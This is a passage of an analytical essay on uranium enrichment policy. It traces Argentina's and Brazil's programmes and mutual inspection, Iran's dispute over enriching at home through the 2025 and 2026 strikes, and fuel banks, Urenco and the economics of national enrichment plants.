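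CNEA's staff proposed a secret enrichment plant on 14 June 1978, three months after Carter signed the act. When Castro Madero made the plant public, he justified it as a response to the American cut-off. The cut-off explains the timing and secrecy better than the aim, because CNEA had already planned a complete fuel cycle in its programme for 1975 to 1985. It had also agreed in 1977 to build Peru a research reactor of a type that needed enriched fuel. According to an internal memorandum, the project was meant to let CNEA make its own fuel for research reactors and to give Argentina bargaining power in a field that mattered to its security.

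INVAP's engineers began work at the Villa Golf laboratory near the Andean town of Bariloche, then moved to a remote site at Pilcaniyeu, where they first worked in a sheep-shearing shed. They chose gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous membranes that the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. They had to develop the membranes and compressor seals themselves because the American designs were secret. They enriched their first gram of uranium in February 1981. In January 1983 the project's chief of operations noted that the full-scale test module was leaking badly.

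The decisive test ended on 18 November 1983. The target was 0.80 per cent uranium-235, and the test reached 0.781 per cent, compared with 0.71 per cent in natural uranium. Castro Madero announced that day that Argentina could enrich uranium, three weeks before the generals handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. The CIA memorandum *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) suggested that Castro Madero was trying to persuade the new government to keep funding the programme. The agency thought the announcement had surprised Alfonsín's team, but Dunlap found that Castro Madero had told Alfonsín privately a week earlier.

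### Autonomy, weapons or rivalry

In both countries, the evidence is strongest for autonomy as a motive. Argentina accepted worse and more expensive equipment to avoid conditions on its whole programme, and Dunlap finds that its nuclear aims hardly changed when the military took power in 1976. The military government sharply raised the budget, but its police also kidnapped 25 of CNEA's staff, 15 of whom are still missing. In Brazil, the 1978 meeting suggests that Geisel wanted centrifuges more than he wanted to stay outside the NPT, since a president set on building a bomb would have had little reason to consider a treaty that forbade one.

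The evidence for a weapons option is stronger for Brazil than for Argentina. A secret document sent to Brazil's president in February 1985 listed the parallel programme's purposes as wide use of nuclear energy, naval propulsion and "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes". The NPT denies such devices to states without nuclear weapons, even for peaceful purposes. The air force had also dug test shafts at its Serra do Cachimbo base, and President Fernando Collor closed them at a public ceremony in September 1990. The Carnegie Endowment reported allegations that the programme included weapon design. Some Brazilian officers therefore wanted to be able to explode a device. It is much less clear whether the government ever decided to build one, and many of the records are still secret.

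In Argentina, General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the junta during the 1982 Falklands war, had a group of officers and scientists plan a laboratory to make plutonium metal for a bomb. The plan did not involve the enrichment plant, and Castro Madero opposed it. In *El plan de Galtieri para hacer la bomba atómica*, a press account reposted by Notife, a fellow admiral recalled him warning that if Argentina built one bomb, the British would drop ten. According to a Wilson Center summary, American intelligence analysts acknowledged "great uncertainty" after the war and thought the military leaders were emotionally drawn to a weapon but less able to build one.

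Pilcaniyeu could have supplied a bomb programme if CNEA had completed it as planned, with a capacity of between 2,000 and 20,000 SWU a year. By Holdren's figure of 10,000 SWU for a simple gun-type bomb, the largest version could have made enough material for two bombs a year, and the smallest enough for one every five years. The CIA warned that once a country can enrich uranium to 20 per cent, going on to weapons grade is a political decision rather than a technical problem, but in 1983 Argentina had not yet reached 1 per cent.

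Rivalry between Brazil and Argentina explains less than outsiders assumed at the time. Brazilian officials compared themselves with Argentina in 1974, and the CIA reported in 1983 that officers in Brazil and Chile were using the Argentine announcement to argue for uninspected research of their own. But Brazil's parallel programme was already four years old. In a letter sent before the announcement and published by the Wilson Center, Argentina's last military president, Reynaldo Bignone, presented the plant to his Brazilian counterpart as a step towards Latin American self-sufficiency. The Brazilian government publicly congratulated Argentina. The two countries had also opposed the NPT together and signed an agreement on nuclear co-operation in 1980. In a 2025 interview with BBC News Brasil, quoted in Correio Braziliense's *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?*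 (2026), Patti said that Brazil had never faced a serious threat from Argentina or anyone else.

### Neighbours as inspectors

Although relations were good, neither government could verify what the other was doing, and a secret enrichment plant next door was a reasonable cause for concern, whatever its owners intended. Alfonsín and Sarney began to address this in November 1985, when they met at the border town of Foz do Iguaçu and set up a joint working group on nuclear policy. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney round Pilcaniyeu. Sarney wrote to him before announcing Brazil's own success in enrichment that September, and in April 1988 took him to the navy's centrifuge plant at Iperó. A president's tour could verify very little, but the visits showed that each government would open its most sensitive plant to the other before opening it to anyone else.

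Their successors made the visits a legal requirement. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, renounced all nuclear explosives, and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each state keeps records of all its nuclear material and reports them to ABACC, and specialists from each country inspect the other's plants. In December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that also placed all nuclear material in both countries under international safeguards. It took effect in March 1994.

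The arrangement did not restrict enrichment because safeguards track the material. Inspectors weigh the cylinders of uranium gas that enter and leave a plant, measure the share of uranium-235 in samples, and compare the totals with the operator's records. They don't need to learn how the machines work to do this. If the figures balance and the product stays at the declared enrichment level, the state may continue enriching.

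Both governments thereby accepted roughly the duties they had rejected in the NPT. The duties now applied equally to two neighbours, whereas the NPT divides its members into states with nuclear weapons and states without. Pettit's distinction between a constraint that a state has helped to write and one that others impose fits this case well. The governments also had more practical reasons to accept, since elected leaders had less use for the military's secret projects, the debt crisis had left little money for them, and the main suppliers were making full safeguards a condition of sale.

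Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998, but by then membership changed little in practice. In 1994 Argentina had already joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose export rules it had spent years evading, and Brazil followed in 1996.

### Resende, the Additional Protocol and the submarine

Argentina's enrichment plant stopped production in 1989. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* reports that the government announced a revival in 2006 and expected the plant to run by September 2011. In June 2014, MercoPress' *Argentina to restart production of enriched uranium in Patagonia plant* (2014) reported that a minister was still promising production would resume in five weeks.

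Brazil went further and built a commercial plant with the navy's centrifuges at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. In 2004 its government put panels around the machines and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, saying that it had to protect a national industrial secret. The inspectors were worried because measurements at the entrance and exit of a cascade cannot show whether an operator has fitted an extra pipe inside it to draw off gas or reconnected the machines to reach a higher enrichment. Some foreign experts also suspected that the panels hid designs or parts from Europe. Under a settlement reached late that year, inspectors may see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but the machines themselves stay covered.

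That was a fair solution for a declared plant, since the piping reveals a change of use and Urenco guards its own designs just as closely. It does not help detect a plant that a government has not declared. The IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol in 1997 to detect such plants, after missing Iraq's secret weapons programme. States that sign it must declare more, including where they make centrifuge parts, and must admit inspectors to undeclared sites at short notice.

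Brazil has refused to sign the Additional Protocol. Patti links the opposition to industrial secrets, and in its 2008 national defence strategy Brazil also said it would accept no further safeguards until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazilian diplomats also argue that inspection by a neighbour already goes beyond what most countries accept. The Nuclear Suppliers Group partly conceded this in 2011, when it made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology but allowed a regional system such as ABACC to stand in for it. But the two countries' history weakens Brazil's case, because Villa Golf and the parallel programme were both undeclared, and American intelligence missed Argentina's plant for five years.

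Few Brazilian politicians call for a bomb today, but Renan Santos, a candidate in the 2026 presidential election, said in August that Brazil must discuss having nuclear weapons if it wants to sit at the table with the great powers. He thought Brazil could not build them within ten years.

The Brazilian navy's nuclear-powered submarine creates a more immediate problem for inspectors. The navy plans to arm it only with conventional torpedoes, and the NPT does not prohibit nuclear propulsion. But a submarine carries its reactor fuel out of inspectors' sight for months, and the navy wants to keep the vessel's design secret. Safeguards agreements therefore let a state use nuclear material for submarine propulsion under a special arrangement with the IAEA. South Korea, which also wants nuclear submarines, asked in September 2026 to begin talks on such an arrangement, according to The Korea Times'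 *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

Brazil has been negotiating its own arrangement since 2021 and had not reached agreement by March 2026. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wants strict inspection, while the navy fears that inspectors would learn sensitive details. That month, the head of the navy's nuclear programme, Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, said in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) that Brazil can neither give up the submarine nor yield to pressure to reveal its details.

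Both sides still have time to negotiate. The project began in 1979, and the navy is still assembling a land-based prototype of the reactor at Iperó. The project and four conventional submarines have together cost about 40 billion reais since 2008. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the navy now expects to finish the submarine in 2038, thirteen years late, and says it needs another $194 million a year.

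## Iran's insistence on enrichment at home

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and so accepted the duties that Brazil and Argentina refused for decades. Its governments have still insisted on enriching uranium at home, despite sanctions, sabotage and two wars. Their main argument is that foreign suppliers took Iran's money or signed contracts with it and then failed to deliver. Critics reply that Iran has no use for an enrichment plant it once kept secret, because Russia fuels its only power reactor.

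### Eurodif, Bushehr and the Tehran reactor

In the mid-1970s the Shah's government planned about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power and expected to buy most of the technology abroad. It lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the Eurodif enrichment plant and took an indirect 10 per cent stake in it, which entitled Iran to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme, stopped paying and asked for its loan back. France withheld the uranium, and the two governments quarrelled until 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif.

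The West German company Kraftwerk Union began building two large reactors at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, in 1975. It stopped work in 1979 because Iran had fallen behind on its payments, although one reactor was well over half finished. Iraqi aircraft bombed the site repeatedly during the war of 1980 to 1988. After the war, Iran asked the Germans to return, but their government would not allow it, and the United States pressed other suppliers to refuse. Russia took over in 1995, and the reactor first supplied electricity in 2011.

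The Tehran research reactor, which makes medical isotopes, is a third example. The United States built it in the 1960s and cut off its fuel after the revolution, keeping money that Iran had already paid. Argentina's INVAP then redesigned the core to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, and in 1993 Argentina delivered about 116 kilograms of that uranium.

The Iranian government was partly responsible for the first two failures, since it cancelled contracts and stopped paying before the suppliers withdrew. But the suppliers' later refusals were political, and no payment would have changed them. The history also does not explain how the demand began, since the Shah's officials were already resisting an American veto over reprocessing in the 1970s, when every supplier wanted Iran's business.

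### Eighteen years of concealment

Iran started work on centrifuges in 1985, during the war with Iraq, when it had no working power reactor to fuel. Two years later it bought designs and parts from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge drawings while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. The work stayed secret until August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed a large plant under construction at Natanz.

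Inspectors then found that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 and had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran. Its safeguards agreement required it to report both, but it had reported neither. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and it referred the case to the Security Council the following February.

Iranian officials say that secrecy was the only way to buy equipment because the United States blocked open purchases. In 1997, for example, China dropped a deal to supply a uranium conversion plant under American pressure. This could explain why Iran hid its suppliers, but it explains much less well why Iran hid nuclear material from inspectors, who have no power to stop a declared programme.

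Some of the work also had a military purpose. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a co-ordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device until the end of 2003, with some activities continuing until 2009. It found no credible sign that this work continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material to it. Iran has always denied seeking a nuclear weapon.

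In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had notified the IAEA a few days earlier, apparently because it knew they had found the plant. Fordow had room for about 3,000 first-generation centrifuges, each with an output of roughly 0.9 SWU a year. At that capacity it would have needed more than fifty years to make one year's fuel for a large reactor, but under a year to enrich reactor-grade uranium from Natanz into enough weapon-grade uranium for one implosion bomb.

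### The European proposals of 2005 and 2006

Britain, France and Germany began negotiating with Iran in 2003. Under an agreement signed in Paris in November 2004, Iran suspended enrichment while the talks lasted, and the Europeans acknowledged that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation.

On 5 August 2005 the three governments offered Iran a long-term agreement. They would support the sale of reactors and fuel and help set up a fuel reserve holding five years' supply in a third country acceptable to both sides. In return Iran would make a binding commitment to give up enrichment, reprocessing and a planned heavy-water reactor, send its used fuel abroad, and promise never to leave the NPT. The parties would review the agreement every ten years.

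Iran rejected the offer within days and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. Its negotiators had proposed a small enrichment plant under inspection, and they objected that the Europeans wanted to make a temporary suspension permanent. The fuel reserve would also have been held outside Iran, under someone else's control, which made it a weak guarantee for a government that cited Eurodif. Still, five years' fuel would have given Iran much more time to find another supplier than most reactor owners have.

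Russia meanwhile proposed that Iran own part of an enrichment plant on Russian territory, without access to the machines. Iran was willing to discuss this only in addition to enrichment at home, and the talks failed in early 2006.

That June the United States, Russia and China joined the three European governments in making a larger offer. It included help with new light-water reactors, a share in an enrichment centre in Russia, and an IAEA-supervised reserve of up to five years' fuel. The six governments dropped the demand for a permanent renunciation and would review the ban on enrichment once inspectors had settled their questions about Iran's past and confirmed that it had no undeclared activities.

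But Iran had to suspend enrichment before negotiations began, and it refused. The Security Council made suspension mandatory in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December. The six improved their offer in 2008 and suggested that neither side add centrifuges or sanctions during preliminary talks, but Iran still did not suspend enrichment. It had been willing to pause enrichment in 2004, but it would not accept an open-ended pause as a condition for talks.

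### The fuel swap and the Tehran Declaration

In 2009 the Argentine fuel for the Tehran reactor was running out, and Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more. American officials saw a way to both supply the reactor and shrink Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Under a draft that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, presented in October, Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 3.5 per cent to Russia by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it to just under 20 per cent, France would make it into fuel, and Iran would get about 120 kilograms back roughly a year later.

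The shipment was about three-quarters of Iran's stock. The rest would not have been enough for a bomb, and the Americans hoped to use the delay to negotiate. Iran's negotiators accepted the idea in principle, but politicians of every faction in Tehran attacked it. Handing over the uranium first meant trusting Russia and France to deliver later, and Iranian officials pointed out that France had already kept their uranium once. They asked instead to swap smaller batches for finished fuel inside Iran. This would have protected Iran from another default but removed the advantage the other side wanted, and the plan collapsed.

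In February 2010 Iran started enriching uranium to 20 per cent itself. Brazil and Turkey then tried to revive the swap. In the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010, Iran agreed to deposit the same 1,200 kilograms in Turkey within a month. The uranium would remain Iranian property until the 120 kilograms of fuel arrived, and Turkey would return it if the suppliers did not keep their commitments.

The terms addressed Iran's fear of losing its uranium and matched much of what President Barack Obama had described in a letter to Brazil's president a month earlier. But Iran's stock had grown by some 40 per cent since October, so the deposit would have removed only about half of it and left roughly enough for a weapon. Iran also planned to keep enriching to 20 per cent. The next day, the United States announced that the main powers had agreed on new sanctions. The Security Council adopted them on 9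 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

Iran loaded its first home-made fuel plate into the Tehran reactor in February 2012. This is the best evidence for its case for enriching at home, because the reactor needed fuel and Iran made it after negotiations to buy it had failed. Learning to make this fuel also took Iran most of the way from ordinary reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium.

### The limits of 2015

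An agreement became possible after the United States stopped insisting that Iran end enrichment. On 14 July 2015 Iran and the six powers announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an unsigned political agreement that limited enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. For ten years it would enrich with at most 5,060 first-generation machines, all at Natanz, and keep another 1,044 at Fordow without enriching uranium there. For fifteen years it would enrich to at most 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. It would also redesign the heavy-water reactor at Arak to make little plutonium, and apply the Additional Protocol. Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge production for twenty years and its uranium mills for twenty-five.

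The negotiators chose these numbers to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The permitted centrifuges could perform about 4,500 SWU a year, which is a little less than Holdren's figure for one implosion weapon and enough for only about 3 per cent of the fuel for one large reactor. Iran accepted a plant too small to protect it against a fuel cut-off, and in return it kept its enrichment skills and the other powers accepted its right to run a plant.

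Iran carried out its side of the deal, shipping about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia in December 2015. On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored US sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the limits. Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried and failed to preserve the promised trade. From July 2019 it exceeded one limit after another. It resumed enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

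Iranian officials now had a stronger example than Eurodif, since the United States had broken an agreement that Iran was observing. But the breach didn't give Iran a civilian reason to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. Iran mentioned medical isotopes and, at times, naval propulsion, though the Tehran reactor ran on 20 per cent fuel and Iran had no nuclear ship. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level. By the formula and tails that Holdren used, making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from 60 per cent uranium takes only about 5 SWU, because more than 97 per cent of the enrichment work is already done.

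The most plausible explanation is that Iran raised its enrichment level to gain leverage. It announced each step in advance and offered to reverse the steps if sanctions ended, and American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that it was not building a weapon. But this policy made each step a threat. A bargaining position that depends on a short breakout time gives other governments the same reason for alarm as a weapons programme would.

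### The regional consortium and the strikes of June 2025

American and Iranian negotiators resumed talks in April 2025, with Oman mediating. At the end of May the United States proposed a consortium in which Iran and neighbouring states would enrich uranium together. According to press accounts, Iran could have kept enriching uranium to about 3 per cent for a limited time, but would have had to stop enriching on its own soil once the consortium could supply it. The United States also offered help with new reactors.

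Iran was interested in a consortium on its own territory. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American version on 4 June, saying that even a hundred power stations would be useless to a country that had to ask the United States for their fuel. He feared that the fuel could be cut off and also objected to Iran being subordinate to another state. A plant abroad would address neither concern, even if Iran owned part of it. Other members of the consortium might have made a cut-off harder, but Iran had already owned a tenth of a foreign plant, and that experience gave it reason to doubt such protection.

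On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, for the first time in almost twenty years, because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran replied by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, two days before negotiators were due to meet again. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September Britain, France and Germany restored the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted.

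Owning its enrichment plants had protected Iran against suppliers but not against air strikes. The Bushehr reactor still ran on Russian fuel, now enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

### War and negotiation in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei in the first strikes. They also bombed nuclear sites again, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). A ceasefire paused the fighting in April, and the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum in June. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) recounts that the memorandum soon failed because they disagreed about the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.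 Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) lists enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of sites and snap inspections as the nuclear questions that remained before attacks interrupted the talks that month.

Inspectors cannot tell what Iran still has. In November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had lost continuous knowledge of the stockpile about eighteen months earlier and could not confirm that the programme was peaceful. In October he had said he saw no sign that Iran was repairing its damaged sites. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

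Iran allows inspections at Bushehr but not at the bombed sites. In Xinhua's *بقائي* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei argued that American threats continued and that the IAEA had no procedure for inspecting damaged facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran has reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help someone choose targets. But the assurance American negotiators gave in 1968 covered only enrichment under safeguards, so Iran's legal claim weakens the longer it keeps inspectors out.

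Early in November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed a settlement. According to 1news.az's *Media*, which relayed the report, the United States would allow enrichment in Iran up to 3.67 per cent and was considering releasing $6 billion to $9 billion in frozen assets. The parties were also discussing the return of inspectors and a third country's role in handling the highly enriched uranium. According to *Iran khẳng định chưa đàm phán về chương trình hạt nhân*, a Vietnam News Agency dispatch in Báo Mới, the report relied on unnamed sources and neither government had confirmed it.

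If the report is right, the United States has accepted the 2015 ceiling on enrichment and dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium at home. Iran's known plants are in ruins, so the concession would bring it little fuel for years, but it would keep the right to enrich that it has defended since 2005.

Baghaei denied on 15 November that the two sides were discussing any suspension or reduction of enrichment. "We are not at that stage at all right now," he said in Report.az's *Baghaei* (2026). His denial does not rule out messages through mediators. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reports that Iran had sent the United States a nuclear proposal through Qatar ten days earlier, but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands, including an end to the American naval blockade and relief from sanctions.

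Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave a different reason for refusing to stop enrichment. In October he asked whether a country could claim to have a nuclear industry without having the first stage of the process, and he called the industry a driver of science and technology. His argument is about learning, which a guaranteed supply of fuel would not provide.

Iran and the United States disagree over the stockpile at least as much as over enrichment. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in June 2025. Israel National News' *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations* reports that Trump wants Iran to hand it over, and that earlier talks considered diluting it inside Iran under international supervision. The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi,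 ruled out sending it abroad. Iran exported most of its enriched uranium in 2015, when it could make more. Now that its plants are damaged, the stockpile is much harder to replace and is probably Iran's strongest bargaining asset.

Iran's parliament is also debating whether to leave the NPT, which Article X permits on three months' notice. Some members argue that Iran never received the civilian technology the treaty promised, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, and some openly want nuclear weapons. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for withdrawal. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said in TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* that members had already drafted the bills and would pass them quickly once the state decided.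 The state had not decided by late November, and the foreign ministry said that Iran was still observing the treaty, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. Withdrawal would end Iran's safeguards agreement under the treaty, and with it the inspectors' right to visit Bushehr. Iran could also no longer invoke Article IV, which Baghaei still cited in Vetogate's *إيران* (2026) as the basis for its right to enrich.

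## Fuel guarantees and the states that gave up enrichment

Iran turned down a foreign fuel reserve and two offers of a share in an enrichment plant abroad. Governments had discussed such arrangements since the 1970s as a way to persuade states that depend on foreign fuel not to build their own enrichment plants, and several now exist. Most countries with reactors buy enriched uranium abroad and have shown little interest in making it. Among the others, the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in return for American co-operation, Saudi Arabia refused to, and South Korea is trying to loosen limits it accepted long ago.

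### The expert report of 2005

In June 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked a group of experts to study ways of placing enrichment and reprocessing under more than one government. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, chaired the group. His *Which Way Forward For Multilateral Approaches?* (Pellaud, 2005) listed four earlier attempts between 1975 and 1987, none of which produced a plant or a guarantee. They included a study of regional fuel centres and a committee on assurances of supply.

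The group set out five options in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005):

1. Suppliers could offer longer and more transparent contracts backed by their governments, and might lease fuel and take it back after use.
2. Governments could guarantee supply together, with the IAEA as guarantor or as the keeper of a fuel bank.
3. Owners of existing national plants could voluntarily bring in foreign partners.
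4. Groups of states, especially neighbours, could build new plants and own or manage them jointly.
5. If nuclear power expanded greatly, whole regions could run the fuel cycle under much stronger joint arrangements.

The experts wanted all of this to be voluntary. They acknowledged that a binding rule against purely national enrichment would change the scope of Article IV. Governments have since done the most with the second option, which requires the least from the companies and states that already own plants.

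### The reserves in Kazakhstan and Russia

The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, started it in 2006 by pledging $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the Emirates, Kuwait and Norway did so. The EU gave more than €24 million, according to EEAS's *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational* (2019). The bank opened in December 2019.

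A state can buy from the bank only if the supply to a power reactor has been disrupted and the state cannot obtain uranium on the commercial market (IAEA 2017). The state also needs a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material and a clean record under that agreement. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request qualifies. The buyer pays the market price and may not enrich the uranium further without the agency's consent.

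These conditions make sense for a bank meant to discourage weapons programmes, but they exclude a state in Iran's position, whose safeguards record is in dispute. The bank is also small. The agency estimates that its 90 tonnes could run one reactor, enough to power a large city, for three years, so South Korea's fleet of about 26 reactors would use up the stock in roughly six weeks. The bank also holds only uranium gas, which a factory must still turn into fuel assemblies of the right design.

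No state had requested uranium from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank since it opened, the host plant said, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That may mean that the market works and the bank reassures its customers, or that the states most worried about a supply cut-off do not think the bank would help them.

Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk, where it also runs the international enrichment centre. Russia paid for the reserve's 120 tonnes of uranium and has agreed to release it when the IAEA's director general asks. Because the uranium is on Russian soil, the guarantee depends on Russia's willingness to let it leave. After 2022 the guarantee was of little use to Ukraine, a part-owner of the centre.

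### Why developing states objected

In 2006 six supplier countries proposed fuel guarantees for states that chose not to build enrichment plants. Many developing countries saw this as an attempt to get them to trade away a right under Article IV. They feared that an optional guarantee would later become the only acceptable way to get fuel, and that the existing enrichers would keep their plants while everyone else relied on a promise of supply. Some also thought the suppliers were solving a problem of their own. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser 2009) supports that suspicion, tracing the debate largely to concern about more countries acquiring the technology.

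In November 2009 the IAEA's board approved the Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and South Africa among those against. A year later it approved the agency's own fuel bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. By then the bank's supporters had dropped any demand that states renounce enrichment. The IAEA states that the bank must not distort the market and does not affect members' rights to develop their own fuel-cycle plants.

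That concession made the bank acceptable but weakened its purpose. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, still described it in World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* as a neutral supply that would spare countries from developing their own. It may do that for a government worried only about being cut off, but it doesn't provide the learning or the independence that Iranian and Brazilian officials wanted, and no state has given up enrichment to gain access to it.

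### Shared ownership in Urenco

Urenco is the strongest example of joint ownership. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it through the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT came into force. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German utilities own the rest. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on matters such as exports and technology transfers. West Germany thus obtained an enrichment plant on its own territory without the alarm that a national one would have caused so soon after the war.

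Each partner could also obstruct the others. In 1978 the Dutch parliament held up Urenco's contract to supply Brazil because it wanted stricter controls on the plutonium the fuel would produce. A state that joins such a company gives up some freedom of action but gains a veto over its partners.

A newcomer probably could not get the same terms. Urenco's three founders had all been developing centrifuges and pooled what they knew, whereas Eurodif's foreign partners, and later Angarsk's, bought into someone else's technology without gaining access to it. Sharing knowledge among partners is also risky, as Abdul Qadeer Khan showed when he took centrifuge drawings from Urenco's Dutch supply chain. Suppliers today would therefore offer a share in the output and perhaps a seat on the board, which eases the fear of a cut-off more than a simple contract would but does not teach the buyer to enrich.

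In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, set conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Until then it had only asked exporters to show restraint. Under the new guidelines, the buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, must not be in breach of its safeguards agreement, must control its own exports, and must promise the supplier peaceful use and adequate physical protection. It must also have the Additional Protocol in force or, until then, other suitable safeguards arranged with the IAEA, such as the regional system that Argentina and Brazil share.

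Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, even a buyer that meets every condition should get an enrichment plant only as a "black box", on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it. The plant should not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. The guidelines are not legally binding, and members apply them through their own export laws.

### What a national plant costs

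A one-gigawatt reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, according to the figures Holdren used. The spot price of enrichment fell below $40 per SWU in 2018 and had reached about $220 by late 2025. At the higher price, the reactor's enrichment costs $32 million a year, or about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour generated. Many utilities pay less because they signed long contracts when prices were lower.

The best guide to the cost of enriching uranium instead of buying enrichment is the French company Orano's recent expansion at Tricastin. Orano is adding 2.5 million SWU a year for about €1.7 billion, or €680 per SWU of annual capacity. Spread over 25 years at 8 per cent interest, that comes to about €64 per SWU before running costs. At 2018 prices, a new plant of any size would have lost money.

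Small plants do worse because some costs barely shrink with size. If guards, engineers, licensing and accounting cost $50 million a year at any plant, they would add $342 to every SWU at a plant serving one reactor, which is more than the market price. They would add $50 at 1 million SWU a year and only $14 at 3.5 million. On that assumption, a plant begins to compete at roughly 1 million SWU a year, enough for seven large reactors. The real threshold depends on the price and on the machines, but companies build large plants, and each of Urenco's can produce several million SWU a year.

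A newcomer would also have to develop good centrifuges. With Iran's first model, a country would need about 160,000 centrifuges to fuel a single reactor. The mature machines Orano uses each do perhaps fifty times as much work.

Of the three states, only South Korea could justify an enrichment plant on domestic demand. Its fleet needs almost 4 million SWU a year, about the output of one of Urenco's plants. The Emirates' four reactors need about 800,000, close to the threshold. Saudi Arabia plans two reactors with a combined 2.8 gigawatts, which would need about 400,000.

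The high price of an enrichment plant is unlikely to dissuade a government that wants insurance against losing its fuel supply, but a stockpile is cheaper insurance. A year's spare fuel for one reactor would have cost about $100 million at late-2025 prices, and the utility could eventually burn it. The stockpile gives the government time to find another supplier if its current one fails. How long that takes became clearer after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

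### Replacing Russian fuel

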